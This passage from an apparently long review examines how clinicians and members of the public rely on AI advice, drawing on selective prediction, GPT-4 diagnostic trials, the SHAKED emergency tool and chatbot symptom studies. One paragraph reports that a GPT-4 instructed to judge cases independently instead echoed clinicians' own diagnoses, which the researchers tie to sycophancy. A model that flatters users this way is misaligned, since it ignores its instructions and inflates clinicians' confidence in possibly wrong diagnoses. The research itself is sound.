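### Hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong

Another approach, called selective prediction, is to withhold the AI's predictions when they are unreliable. Developers often estimate the benefit of this approach offline by assuming that, when a prediction is withheld, clinicians will decide as they would have without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure.

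Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), any combination of these, or none. The clinicians judged three patients without AI and six with predictions from a real model for each condition. The researchers focused on 28 predictions that were nearly all wrong. One group of clinicians saw these predictions, and the other group saw the message "the model defers to you" instead.

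| On the conditions where the AI was mostly wrong | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Condition present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Condition absent but diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |

Hiding the predictions brought accuracy almost back to its original level, as an offline simulation would have forecast. But clinicians made fewer unnecessary diagnoses than they did without AI and missed more real ones. The increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but clinicians also failed to give necessary treatments 35% more often than without AI, a statistically significant increase. A hospital might reasonably prefer the original mix of errors, since an untreated pneumonia can be more dangerous than an unnecessary course of antibiotics.

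Clinicians may have taken the lack of an AI prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, much as radiologists did when detection software left a growth unmarked. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that they understood the message, but may not have applied it. The predictions still shown may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions.

In the comparison with no AI, the three patients without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later decisions. The comparison between the two groups that used AI avoids this problem. The result is a best case for accuracy, because Jabbour and colleagues chose which predictions to hide knowing that most were wrong. A real system would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and would hide more predictions that could have helped.

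### How much expertise and training protect

Wrong advice lowered accuracy in every experiment that compared it with right advice or with none, including the one with dermatologists. There is also fairly good evidence that clinicians with less training in the task are easier to mislead. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by six points among physicians and by 21 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, although the study was too small to test that difference. In a simulation of breast imaging decisions, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more training cut the odds of automation bias by about 91%. At that rate, if half of junior participants' decisions showed the bias, about 8% of senior participants' decisions would. The sample was small, so the true effect could be much weaker.

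These results may be compatible with the chest X-ray experiment in the previous section, where experience did not predict who benefited from AI. Benefit depends on how clinicians respond to right advice as well as wrong, so an expert who resists both may gain no more than a novice who accepts both. The groups here also differ more, since a radiologist and an emergency doctor differ far more in their ability to read an X-ray than two radiologists with ten and twenty years' experience. Among the intensive care physicians, who all worked in the same specialty, juniors stopped unsafe recommendations about as often as seniors (79% and 83%).

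*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that gave some physicians flawed advice from a language model and others error-free advice. The physicians had already been trained in AI, which is different from training in the medical task, and could choose whether to consult the model. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, gives an enrolment of 50. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the flawed advice still misled the physicians. AI training therefore did not prevent the harm, but the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm, because every physician had been trained.

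### What planted errors can and cannot measure

Errors are far more common in these experiments than they would be with an accurate AI. The share of wrong advice was 21% in the study of dermatologists, 25% in Gaube and colleagues' study of doctors, 33% in the intensive care study and 52% in the pilot study with nurses. As in the laboratory studies, such frequent errors probably make people less complacent, so the experiments may underestimate how much clinicians would over-rely on an accurate AI.

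In the intensive care experiment, physicians stopped about 63 unsafe recommendations and 44 safe ones, so most of their interventions were justified. If only 1% of an AI's recommendations were unsafe and physicians behaved the same way, they would stop about eight unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones out of every 1,000. A physician whose objections were needless 97% of the time would probably start to object less, and would then miss more of the dangerous doses.

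Planted errors can also differ from real ones. Researchers may make the errors too obvious, as Festor and colleagues may have done, which makes clinicians look more vigilant than they are. Researchers can also plant errors in cases that clinicians would easily have got right alone. A real AI may tend to err on cases that are hard for people too, where fewer clinicians would have had a correct answer to change. In 2025, Jabbour and colleagues used a trained model's actual mistakes, so the ten-point loss of accuracy they found is more informative about real errors than a loss from invented ones.

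A fictitious AI could bias the result in either direction. Participants can't ask colleagues about it or draw on past experience with it, so some may assume it works because the researchers chose to show it to them. They would then over-rely on it more than they would at work. Others may suspect a trick, especially after a suggestion that looks absurd, and become more sceptical than usual.

Clinicians are probably less careful when there is no patient. In an online survey, they have little reason to spend ten minutes on a difficult image, and accepting the advice is the quickest way to finish. In a hospital, they could also examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, and a wrong first decision might be corrected before it affected the patient. The Allegheny hotline workers, who handled real reports and could consult the county's records, resisted many scores that a software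 fault had made wrong. But the physicians in the intensive care simulation had no other patients waiting and no time pressure, so they may have caught more errors than they would on a busy shift.

An experiment lasting an hour cannot detect how clinicians' reliance on a tool changes over months or years of use. They may learn where it tends to fail and rely on it less in those cases, but they may also get used to agreeing with it. The radiologists who worked with the blood-clot AI rejected far fewer of its positive results after the first year.

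These biases do not predictably cancel out, so the over-reliance rate in one of these experiments is a poor estimate of the rate in a hospital. Comparisons within an experiment are more dependable. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the clinicians who saw wrong predictions and those who saw the deferral message worked under the same artificial conditions, so the difference in their accuracy is more likely to carry over to practice than either group's accuracy.

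## Doctors using language models on written cases and in an emergency department

Two doctors with the same patient see the same sepsis alert, but they can get different advice from a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4, depending on what they ask and how much of the case they include. In the first studies of doctors using these models, which were based on written cases, the models usually outscored the doctors, but doctors who used them improved their scores by between zero and ten percentage points. In a live emergency department, reviewers approved of nearly all the output they sampled from a tool called SHAKED, yet doctors used it less and less.

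### GPT-4 and 50 physicians

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes of real patients. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. The vignettes were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

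For each case, the physicians gave three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group had written them.

| | Median score | Middle half of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 74% | 63–84% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 66–87% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 82–97% |

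The difference between the two groups of physicians was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better. That rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with usual resources, but the confidence interval is wide (2 to 30 points) because the estimate comes from only three runs through the six cases.

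The score also rewarded thorough writing. Fifteen of the 19 points were for plausible diagnoses and the evidence about them, and four were for the final diagnosis and next steps. A model can list evidence in seconds, while a physician who spends about nine minutes on a case may leave out things she knows. GPT-4's lead in correct diagnoses could therefore have been smaller than its lead in points.

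### Why a better adviser may not raise the score

Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may not have known how to prompt the model. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts, whereas 14 of the 50 physicians had used the chatbot at most once. Physicians may also have stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial tested none of these explanations, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out.

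In the formula for team accuracy, *r* is the chance that a person who is wrong switches to the AI's correct answer. With a chatbot, several things have to happen first:

*r* = P(she asks) × P(she includes the decisive details) × P(she accepts the answer)

Suppose a physician working alone would diagnose 74 of 100 patients correctly, and the model, given each full case, would be right about 22 of the 26 she gets wrong. She asks about half of those 22, includes the decisive details three quarters of the time, and accepts half of the correct answers. Then *r* is about 0.19, and the model corrects about four of her mistakes, raising her score to 78 before subtracting any harm from wrong advice. If she learned to include every detail, the model would correct only one or two more. An offline test in which researchers paste in the full case measures how many of her mistakes the model could correct,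 but not how often she asks, includes the decisive details, or accepts a correct answer.

### A different task, and advice that arrived unasked

The same model helped more with decisions about treatment. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 physicians worked through five cases, again with or without GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2), but physicians using it took about two minutes longer per case.

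Here the physicians got nearly all the benefit available. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) reports median scores of 34% for physicians with usual resources, 41% for physicians with GPT-4 and 42% for GPT-4 alone. The physicians may have used the model better, or there may have been less to gain because GPT-4 was not very good at the task.

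Physicians can also be quite willing to change their minds when given advice they didn't have to ask for. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 physicians a video of an actor describing chest pain and asked four multiple-choice questions. After answering each of the first two, the physicians read an answer that GPT-4 had produced in advance. For the other two, they could question the model themselves. They could revise their answer to every question.

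In the chest-pain study, average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. Assuming no physician changed a right answer to a wrong one, the first group corrected 34% of its wrong answers and the second corrected 47%. The dermatologists who saw an AI's ratings of skin lesions corrected only 10% of theirs. But every physician in the chest-pain study saw the advice, so some of the improvement could have come from reconsidering the question.

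The study also used only one patient, and its result depended on what GPT-4 advised in 2023. At first, only 12% of the physicians chose the correct course, which was to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, while 62% chose a stress test within two or three days. When the researchers repeated the question in May 2024, newer versions of the chatbot sometimes recommended the stress test too, which would have confirmed the mistake most of the physicians had made.

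### Whether the doctor or the model goes first

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) reused the six vignettes from the first trial but changed how clinicians consulted the model. They built a version of GPT-4 instructed to assess each case independently, compare its assessment with the clinician's and comment on both. The 70 clinicians had to paste the whole vignette into the chat, which made it hard to avoid consulting the model or to leave out details. One group consulted the model at the start, and the other did so after writing down their own answers.

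| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with usual resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered first, then saw the model's view | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the model's view first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Both ways of using the model beat the usual resources, and the overall difference between the two ways could be due to chance. The 75% is the average of the second group's first answers, so part of that group's seven-point gain may again come from considering the case a second time.

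These results fit the idea that physicians in the first trial asked the chatbot too rarely or too vaguely. They don't prove it, because Everett and colleagues had no group using ordinary GPT-4. Their participants also had more practice. 39% used generative AI every week, while only 16% of those in the first trial used the chatbot that often. Physicians in the first trial who used it at least monthly seemed to gain about five points more than the others, but the sample was too small to be sure.

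On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the model's view first scored about nine points higher than those who saw it second, probably in part because they were readier to adopt its answers. That helps when the model is good but would hurt with bad advice. Flawed advice from a language model has misled even physicians with AI training. Among clinicians who answered before seeing the model's view, scores on these items rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12.

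The other reason is that the model didn't follow Everett and colleagues' instruction to analyse each case before considering the clinician's answers. In a sample of cases where it had those answers, its supposedly independent list of diagnoses included all three of the clinician's 48% of the time. When it had no clinician's answers, its list included all three diagnoses that a clinician had given for the same case only 3% of the time. The researchers connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

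A clinician will become more confident when the model's answer matches her own, even if the model has only repeated her idea. This resembles the radiologists' mistake of counting the same shadow twice, except that here what she wrote changes the model's advice. An offline test that supplies only the case would miss this problem, because it measures the model's accuracy without a doctor's opinion in the prompt.

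Training doctors to use the model is another option, but the evidence for it is weak. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* reports higher scores on simulated cases when doctors used AI after taking a course. It compared the same volunteers before and after, so practice or enthusiasm could explain some of the improvement.

### Diagnostic software that saved time

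Most of these trials used a general-purpose chatbot. The ALLIANCE trial instead tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model system that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis, according to MedPage Today (2026). In the trial, described in Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Kremer and colleagues gave difficult rheumatology cases to 82 physicians at seven hospitals. The physicians diagnosed each case, consulted either Prof. Valmed or conventional search tools, and then diagnosed it again.

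| | Conventional tools | Prof. Valmed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first-choice diagnosis before consulting | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis afterwards | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Time per case | 206 seconds | 94 seconds |

ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease* reports that the software working alone was also right 33.3% of the time. It was no better than a physician with a search engine. Anyone who had compared the two offline on these cases would have had little reason to expect an advantage in accuracy. Yesil Science, however, presents the findings as a case of raw capability failing to improve human decisions.

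The physicians might still have done better with the software than either did alone. If their errors were independent of the software's, the physician, the software or both would have been right in about 48% of cases, and a physician who always recognised the right answer would have reached that figure. If the software was right wherever the physicians were, they could have reached at most 33.3%. The real maximum is probably between these figures, so the physicians may have missed some of the potential benefit.

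In another rheumatology trial, by Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, medical students using a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. They took longer, at 505 seconds per case compared with 287. Perhaps they used the time to check the model's suggestions, while the physicians in ALLIANCE used the software as a shortcut, but the trials differed in too many other ways to be sure.

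The next table shows the AI's lead in each trial alongside how much physicians gained from using it. The scores measure different things, so only large differences mean much.

| Trial | AI's lead over physicians with usual resources | Physicians' gain from using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 | 16 points | 2 points |
| Treatment decisions with GPT-4 | 8 points | 6.5 points |
| Diagnosis with the customised GPT-4 | 12 points | 7 to 10 points |
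| Rheumatology with Prof. Valmed | −2 points | −2 points |

Physicians gained accuracy only where the AI had a lead over them, and there they gained at least a little on average. But the trial with the largest lead had the smallest gain of the three that used GPT-4. The studies in the first and third rows used the same vignettes and models of about equal strength, so most of the difference between a gain of 2 points and one of 7 to 10 must come from the physicians, how they consulted the model, or chance.

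### A model's second opinions on emergency patients

Models have improved since those GPT-4 trials. Brodeur and colleagues gave the treatment cases to o1-preview, a later OpenAI model, and its median score was 86%, twice GPT-4's. They did not test how well physicians would do with o1-preview's help, and the GPT-4 trials are weak evidence of how well they would.

The same researchers moved from vignettes to real hospital records in a study that Science published in April 2026. They randomly selected patients who had been admitted to a Boston hospital through its emergency department. OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced internists each read the records and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table gives the share of lists that included the correct diagnosis or one very close to it, for the 79 cases in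 the 2024 preprint.

| Information available | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a nurse first assessed the patient | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| On admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The published version has 76 cases. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that at the first stage o1 was right in 67.1% of them and the two physicians in 50.0% and 55.3%. That is 51 cases for o1 and 42 for the better physician.

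The comparison is also fairest at the first stage, because later records included the treating doctors' notes on what they thought was wrong, which the model and the two internists could use. This may be partly why the gap narrowed. But even at the first stage, the internists had only the record, while a doctor in the department can examine the patient and ask questions.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objects to the press release's claim that the model beat doctors in "emergency room decisions". The task was to give a second opinion from records, without managing a patient. Brodeur and colleagues, who ran the study, also note that emergency doctors often need to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, and can leave the exact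 diagnosis for later. The study is good evidence that a model can produce useful second opinions from messy records, but it doesn't show whether a busy doctor would read them.

### SHAKED: good output and falling use

Live tests are less common. Eight of the 20 studies in the review *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* were live or prospective evaluations. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, a newer pilot study in Nature Medicine, tested SHAKED, which combines several language models. The pilot ran for four weeks in the emergency department of a tertiary hospital, which takes the most complicated cases.

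Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, summarises the results of a study that followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the AI tool.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sampled outputs that expert reviewers judged appropriate | 99 of 100 |
| Adverse events detected | 0 |
| Use of the tool over the study | Fell from 68% to 30% |
| Average length of stay | 4.9 hours in both units |
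| Time to complete a consultation | 9.4 minutes shorter with the tool (P = 0.077) |

Reviewers approved almost everything they sampled, so the quality of the output is unlikely to explain why use fell by more than half. But "appropriate" output isn't necessarily useful. If SHAKED correctly suggests a chest X-ray that the doctor has already ordered, a reviewer will approve the suggestion, but the doctor will have wasted a minute reading it. After a few weeks of this, she might reasonably stop looking. Such suggestions count the same in the reviewers' score as advice that would have changed her mind.

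The absence of adverse events is reassuring but limited evidence of safety. If half of the patients were in the unit with the tool and doctors used it for half of those, they used it for about 285 patients. Finding no adverse events in a group that size is still compatible with a true rate of about one in a hundred.

### What a comparison of two units can show

The two units operated during the same weeks in the same hospital, so a flu outbreak or a slow laboratory would probably have affected both. This makes comparing them better than comparing one unit with itself a month earlier. But nobody randomised the patients, and the units may have differed in their staff or in how ill their patients were. If patients normally stayed 5.2 hours in the SHAKED unit and 4.9 in the other, equal stays during the study would mean the tool had saved 18 minutes. Following more patients would not solve this,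 because there would still be only one unit of each kind.

Low use would also make a benefit harder to detect. If opening SHAKED shortened a patient's stay by 20 minutes and doctors opened it for half of their patients, the unit's average would fall by 10 minutes. Stays in emergency departments vary a lot. If the standard deviation were three hours and patients were split evenly between the units, the margin of error on the difference in average stay would be about 21 minutes either way, so a study of this size could easily miss a 10-minute reduction. The identical averages make a large reduction in length of stay unlikely, unless the units differed to begin with.

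The system's developers have claimed larger benefits. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports that Shaked had been in use for six months at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, and that its developers credited it with cutting the time to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. Time to admission and length of stay are different measures, and the system may have improved with use. But the controlled comparison found a much smaller change in consultation times, and that change could have been due to chance.

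The researchers could observe the fall in use directly, so they did not need a second unit for comparison. This fall is the study's most dependable finding about reliance, though it comes from one department over one month.

### How use fell during a shift

Yesil reports that each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open SHAKED by 28%, with a confidence interval from 17% to 38%. Because the figure applies to the odds, the probability falls by less than 28% each hour. The table shows how the probability falls for a doctor who starts her shift with a 60% chance of opening the tool.

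| Hours into the shift | Chance of opening the tool |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 4 | 29% |
| 8 | 10% |

At eight hours, the interval runs from 3% to 25%. Even if the true figure is 25%, a trial that tested this doctor only at the start of her shifts would greatly overestimate her use of the tool. The vignette trials with GPT-4 lasted about an hour, and the participants had nothing else to do.

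Yesil blames tiredness for the decline, which is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Doctors several hours into a shift may have more patients at once, or may spend more time finishing cases they have already diagnosed. The cause matters to a hospital that wants to fix the problem, because shorter shifts would help with tiredness but do little about the other two.

Tiredness during shifts also can't by itself explain why use fell from 68% to 30% over the month. Doctors work both early and late shift hours every week, so unless shifts got longer, tiredness would lower average use by about the same amount each week. Something else must have changed. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which patients the tool was worth opening for.

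Some evidence supports the second idea. The odds of using SHAKED were about three times as high for radiology consultations. A doctor who would otherwise open it 30% of the time, for example, would open it for about 56% of radiology consultations. Such selective use could be sensible, and a hospital that judged SHAKED by its overall rate of use would miss it.

Use doesn't always drop sharply in the first month. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a 30-day pilot with 28 senior physicians in nine specialties, including emergency medicine. Eighteen used the model daily, and five stopped after trying it. They had volunteered, and only had to attend a brief training session. For most of the pilot, the model found information in patients' existing documents that physicians would otherwise have had to search for themselves. SHAKED, by contrast, gave doctors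 something extra to read. A tool that interrupts doctors, as AI Consult does in Kenyan clinics, doesn't depend on them opening it, but it risks causing alert fatigue.

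## Members of the public asking chatbots about symptoms

Doctors who consult a language model can usually tell which details of a case matter and whether an answer is plausible, but people who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms often can't. They also act on the advice without a doctor checking it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether offline scores predict how well members of the public do when they use a chatbot. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using them named one in about a third of cases at most, less often than people who looked things up however they liked.

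### Ten scenarios and three chatbots

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, written as if the participant were the patient, and answered two questions. One asked which service they needed: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an accident and emergency department, or an ambulance. The other asked them to name every medical condition relevant to that choice.

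Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right choice of care. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each scenario. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the combined list. The scenarios were new to the models. They also included irrelevant details, such as the patient's university course, so participants had to work out what to mention.

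Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or, in the control group, anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models with no person involved.

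| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naming a relevant condition** | | | |
| Model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point in a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| **Choosing the right care** | | | |
| Model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

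The control group chose the right care about as often as the chatbot users did. Across all four groups, 43.0% of choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. People tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users' answers named one, about 47% of the control group's would.

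Participants who had used GPT-4o were nevertheless more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots for medical purposes, so a survey of their opinions would have given the wrong impression of how much the chatbot had helped. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that experiments and surveys on using chatbots for self-diagnosis relied largely on what people said they intended to do.

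The scoring probably exaggerates the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any listed condition matched, so a model that lists five conditions has five chances to be right, while participants listed only 1.33 on average. The choice of care doesn't have this problem, because participants and models each picked one option. On that task, the models alone averaged 56.3%, and the gap was about 12 points instead of 60.

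### What was lost in conversation

In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. The intended diagnosis is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

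Bean and colleagues present this as an example of how differently a model can respond to similar messages. But only the participant who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is the classic sign of this kind of bleeding. The other answer was still wrong without that detail, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which is also an emergency and was on the doctors' list for this scenario. An offline test that uses the full scenario always includes the sudden onset, so it would miss this mistake.

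The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. One gave a British participant part of an American phone number and then recommended calling Australia's emergency line.

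The table shows how often a relevant condition was missed at each stage. When the models were given the full scenarios, their responses included a relevant condition in about 95 of every 100 cases. In conversations with participants, this fell to about 69 of every 100, a loss of about 26 due to what participants typed or how the models responded to it. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition in fewer than 35 of every 100 cases, so in at least 34 more, the model had named a relevant condition but the participant's final answer didn't include one.

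Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly more than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

Better descriptions of symptoms would therefore solve only part of the problem. Suppose participants had given the models every relevant detail, and the models had named a relevant condition in 95 of 100 conversations. If participants still included that condition in their answers only half the time, about 48% of their answers would have been correct, roughly what the control group achieved without a chatbot.

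### Role-play, low pay and older models

The participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms might do better or worse. A real patient has more reason to persist and can answer follow-up questions that the scenario doesn't cover. But participants had a written description of the symptoms, whereas a real patient has to notice and describe them, perhaps while frightened or in pain.

Participants earned £2.25 each, so some may have rushed. Rushing could have lowered everyone's scores and made people look worse compared with the models. It doesn't easily explain why the control group named more relevant conditions, since that group had the same reason to rush. But chatting may take more effort than a quick search, so rushing could have affected the chatbot users more.

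The models date from 2024, and newer ones are much more capable. But the older models already scored about 95% on naming conditions when tested alone, so a newer model could help there mainly by handling the conversation better, for example by asking for missing details or making clear which suggestion matters most. Better medical judgement could help more with the choice of care, where the older models were right only 56.3% of the time.

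*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps when a chatbot asks people for more details about their symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, Google researchers had 13,917 people describe their own symptoms in the Fitbit app to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information, either by asking follow-up questions or by requiring a longer conversation.

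The researchers compared the chatbot's five possible diagnoses with those participants said they had received from a healthcare provider. The four versions that drew out more information were on average 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. The chatbot included the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time when it used standard medical-history questions and 72.1% of the time when it chose its own, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer can therefore recover some of the lost information by changing how the chatbot runs the conversation.

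Breda and colleagues attribute the drop in the British experiment largely to users giving incomplete or inaccurate information. But at least as much of the drop occurred after the model had named a relevant condition. Their own study doesn't address that part, because it scored the chatbot's list and not what people concluded or did. Some of its participants had also seen a healthcare provider before they used the chatbot, and may have described their symptoms with the diagnosis in mind.

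### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues tested two cheaper ways of predicting their results. The first used MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing exam questions. They picked 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios, scored each model on them, and compared the scores with those of participants who had used the same model on the matching scenario.

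The models nearly always scored higher on the exam questions than people scored on the scenarios with the models' help. This was true for all 30 combinations of model and scenario when people named conditions, and for 26 of the 30 when they chose care. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. The researchers call the two sets of scores "largely uncorrelated".

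The small number of questions may partly explain that lack of correlation. Only six questions covered tinnitus and ten covered subarachnoid haemorrhage, and with six questions, one more right answer raises a score by 17 points. That much noise could easily hide a real but modest relationship. But it can't explain the size of the gap, since the exam scores were almost always higher.

The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated patients. They told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, ten times per scenario. The simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both considerably higher than the rates for real participants. GPT-4o has medical knowledge even when told to act as if it has none, and it may have been better than most people at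 picking out the symptoms that mattered.

A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people would find hardest. To check, the researchers measured the slope of real users' scores against simulated patients' scores across the scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real users did too, while a slope of 0 would mean no relationship.

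| People using | Slope for choosing care | Slope for naming a condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The simulated patients' success at naming conditions did not predict real people's success. Their success at choosing care may be a more useful predictor than Bean and colleagues suggest when they call that relationship weak. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, the simulated patients chose the right care either every time or never. A slope of 0.33 therefore means that real GPT-4o users chose the right care about 33 percentage points more often in scenarios where simulated patients always succeeded than in those where they always failed. With only ten scenarios, the true difference could be anywhere from 8 to 58 points, and there may be no difference for Command R+.

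### Whether the better model stays better

The symptom study gives little support for using standalone scores even to judge which of two chatbots will help people more. On its own, GPT-4o was 16 points better than Llama 3 at choosing care, but neither model's users did significantly better or worse than the control group. Command R+ had the lowest standalone score for naming conditions, yet it named a relevant condition most often in conversation. Its users then listed the fewest relevant conditions, though the differences between groups were small.

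In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) made the same comparison with 396 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark. They tested GPT-4o and a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, 50 times on each question. They then recruited 650 Americans through Prolific, who answered questions with one of the two models and earned a bonus of ten cents per correct answer. Participants couldn't copy and paste the question, so they had to retype or rephrase it for the chatbot. The table shows results for people who could use the chatbot from the start.

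| Subject | GPT-4o alone | Llama alone | People with GPT-4o | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 99% | 88% | 92% | 86% |
| High school mathematics | 85% | 64% | 70% | 62% |
| College mathematics | 73% | 41% | 52% | 46% |
| Physics | 97% | 62% | 84% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 72% | 49% | 79% | 72% |

GPT-4o outperformed Llama in every subject both offline and with users, but its average lead fell from 25 points offline to nine with users, and to five among those who had to answer each question alone before consulting the chatbot. A company relying on the offline scores would have picked the better model but overestimated its advantage about three- to fivefold. If GPT-4o cost much more to run, it could have been the wrong choice.

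The lead shrank partly because people using GPT-4o were less accurate than GPT-4o alone. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest, it had given a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had left out something important or asked a slightly different question. Accuracy dropped less with Llama, partly because people could sometimes spot its mistakes.

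In this study, most of the loss happened before the model gave its answer, whereas in the symptom study at least half happened afterwards. The tasks may explain this difference, because a person can copy the one answer to a mathematics question but has to choose among the several possibilities a chatbot offers for a headache.

Offline scores were worse at predicting which questions people would get right. The correlation between GPT-4o's or Llama's accuracy when answering a question alone and people's accuracy on it with that model's help was about 0.45. It would have been around 0.9 if people had done as well as the model, with only chance differences between the scores. The model's accuracy alone had a correlation of only about 0.26 with how much the chatbot improved people's accuracy.

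The answer format used in the offline test also affected how closely its scores matched people's results. When the researchers made the models answer with a single letter, as on many benchmark leaderboards, the scores differed from people's results by 21 points on average. When the models could answer freely, as they would in a chat, the average difference was ten points. Letting models answer freely costs a developer almost nothing and requires no human participants.

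An earlier study found a similar pattern in programming. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some worked alone, and others had help from one of seven models, through either a chat window or suggestions that appeared as they typed. The next table combines the two forms of help and lists the models from weakest to strongest on standard coding benchmarks.

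| Model | Change in average time per task |
|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster |
| GPT-4o | 60 seconds faster |

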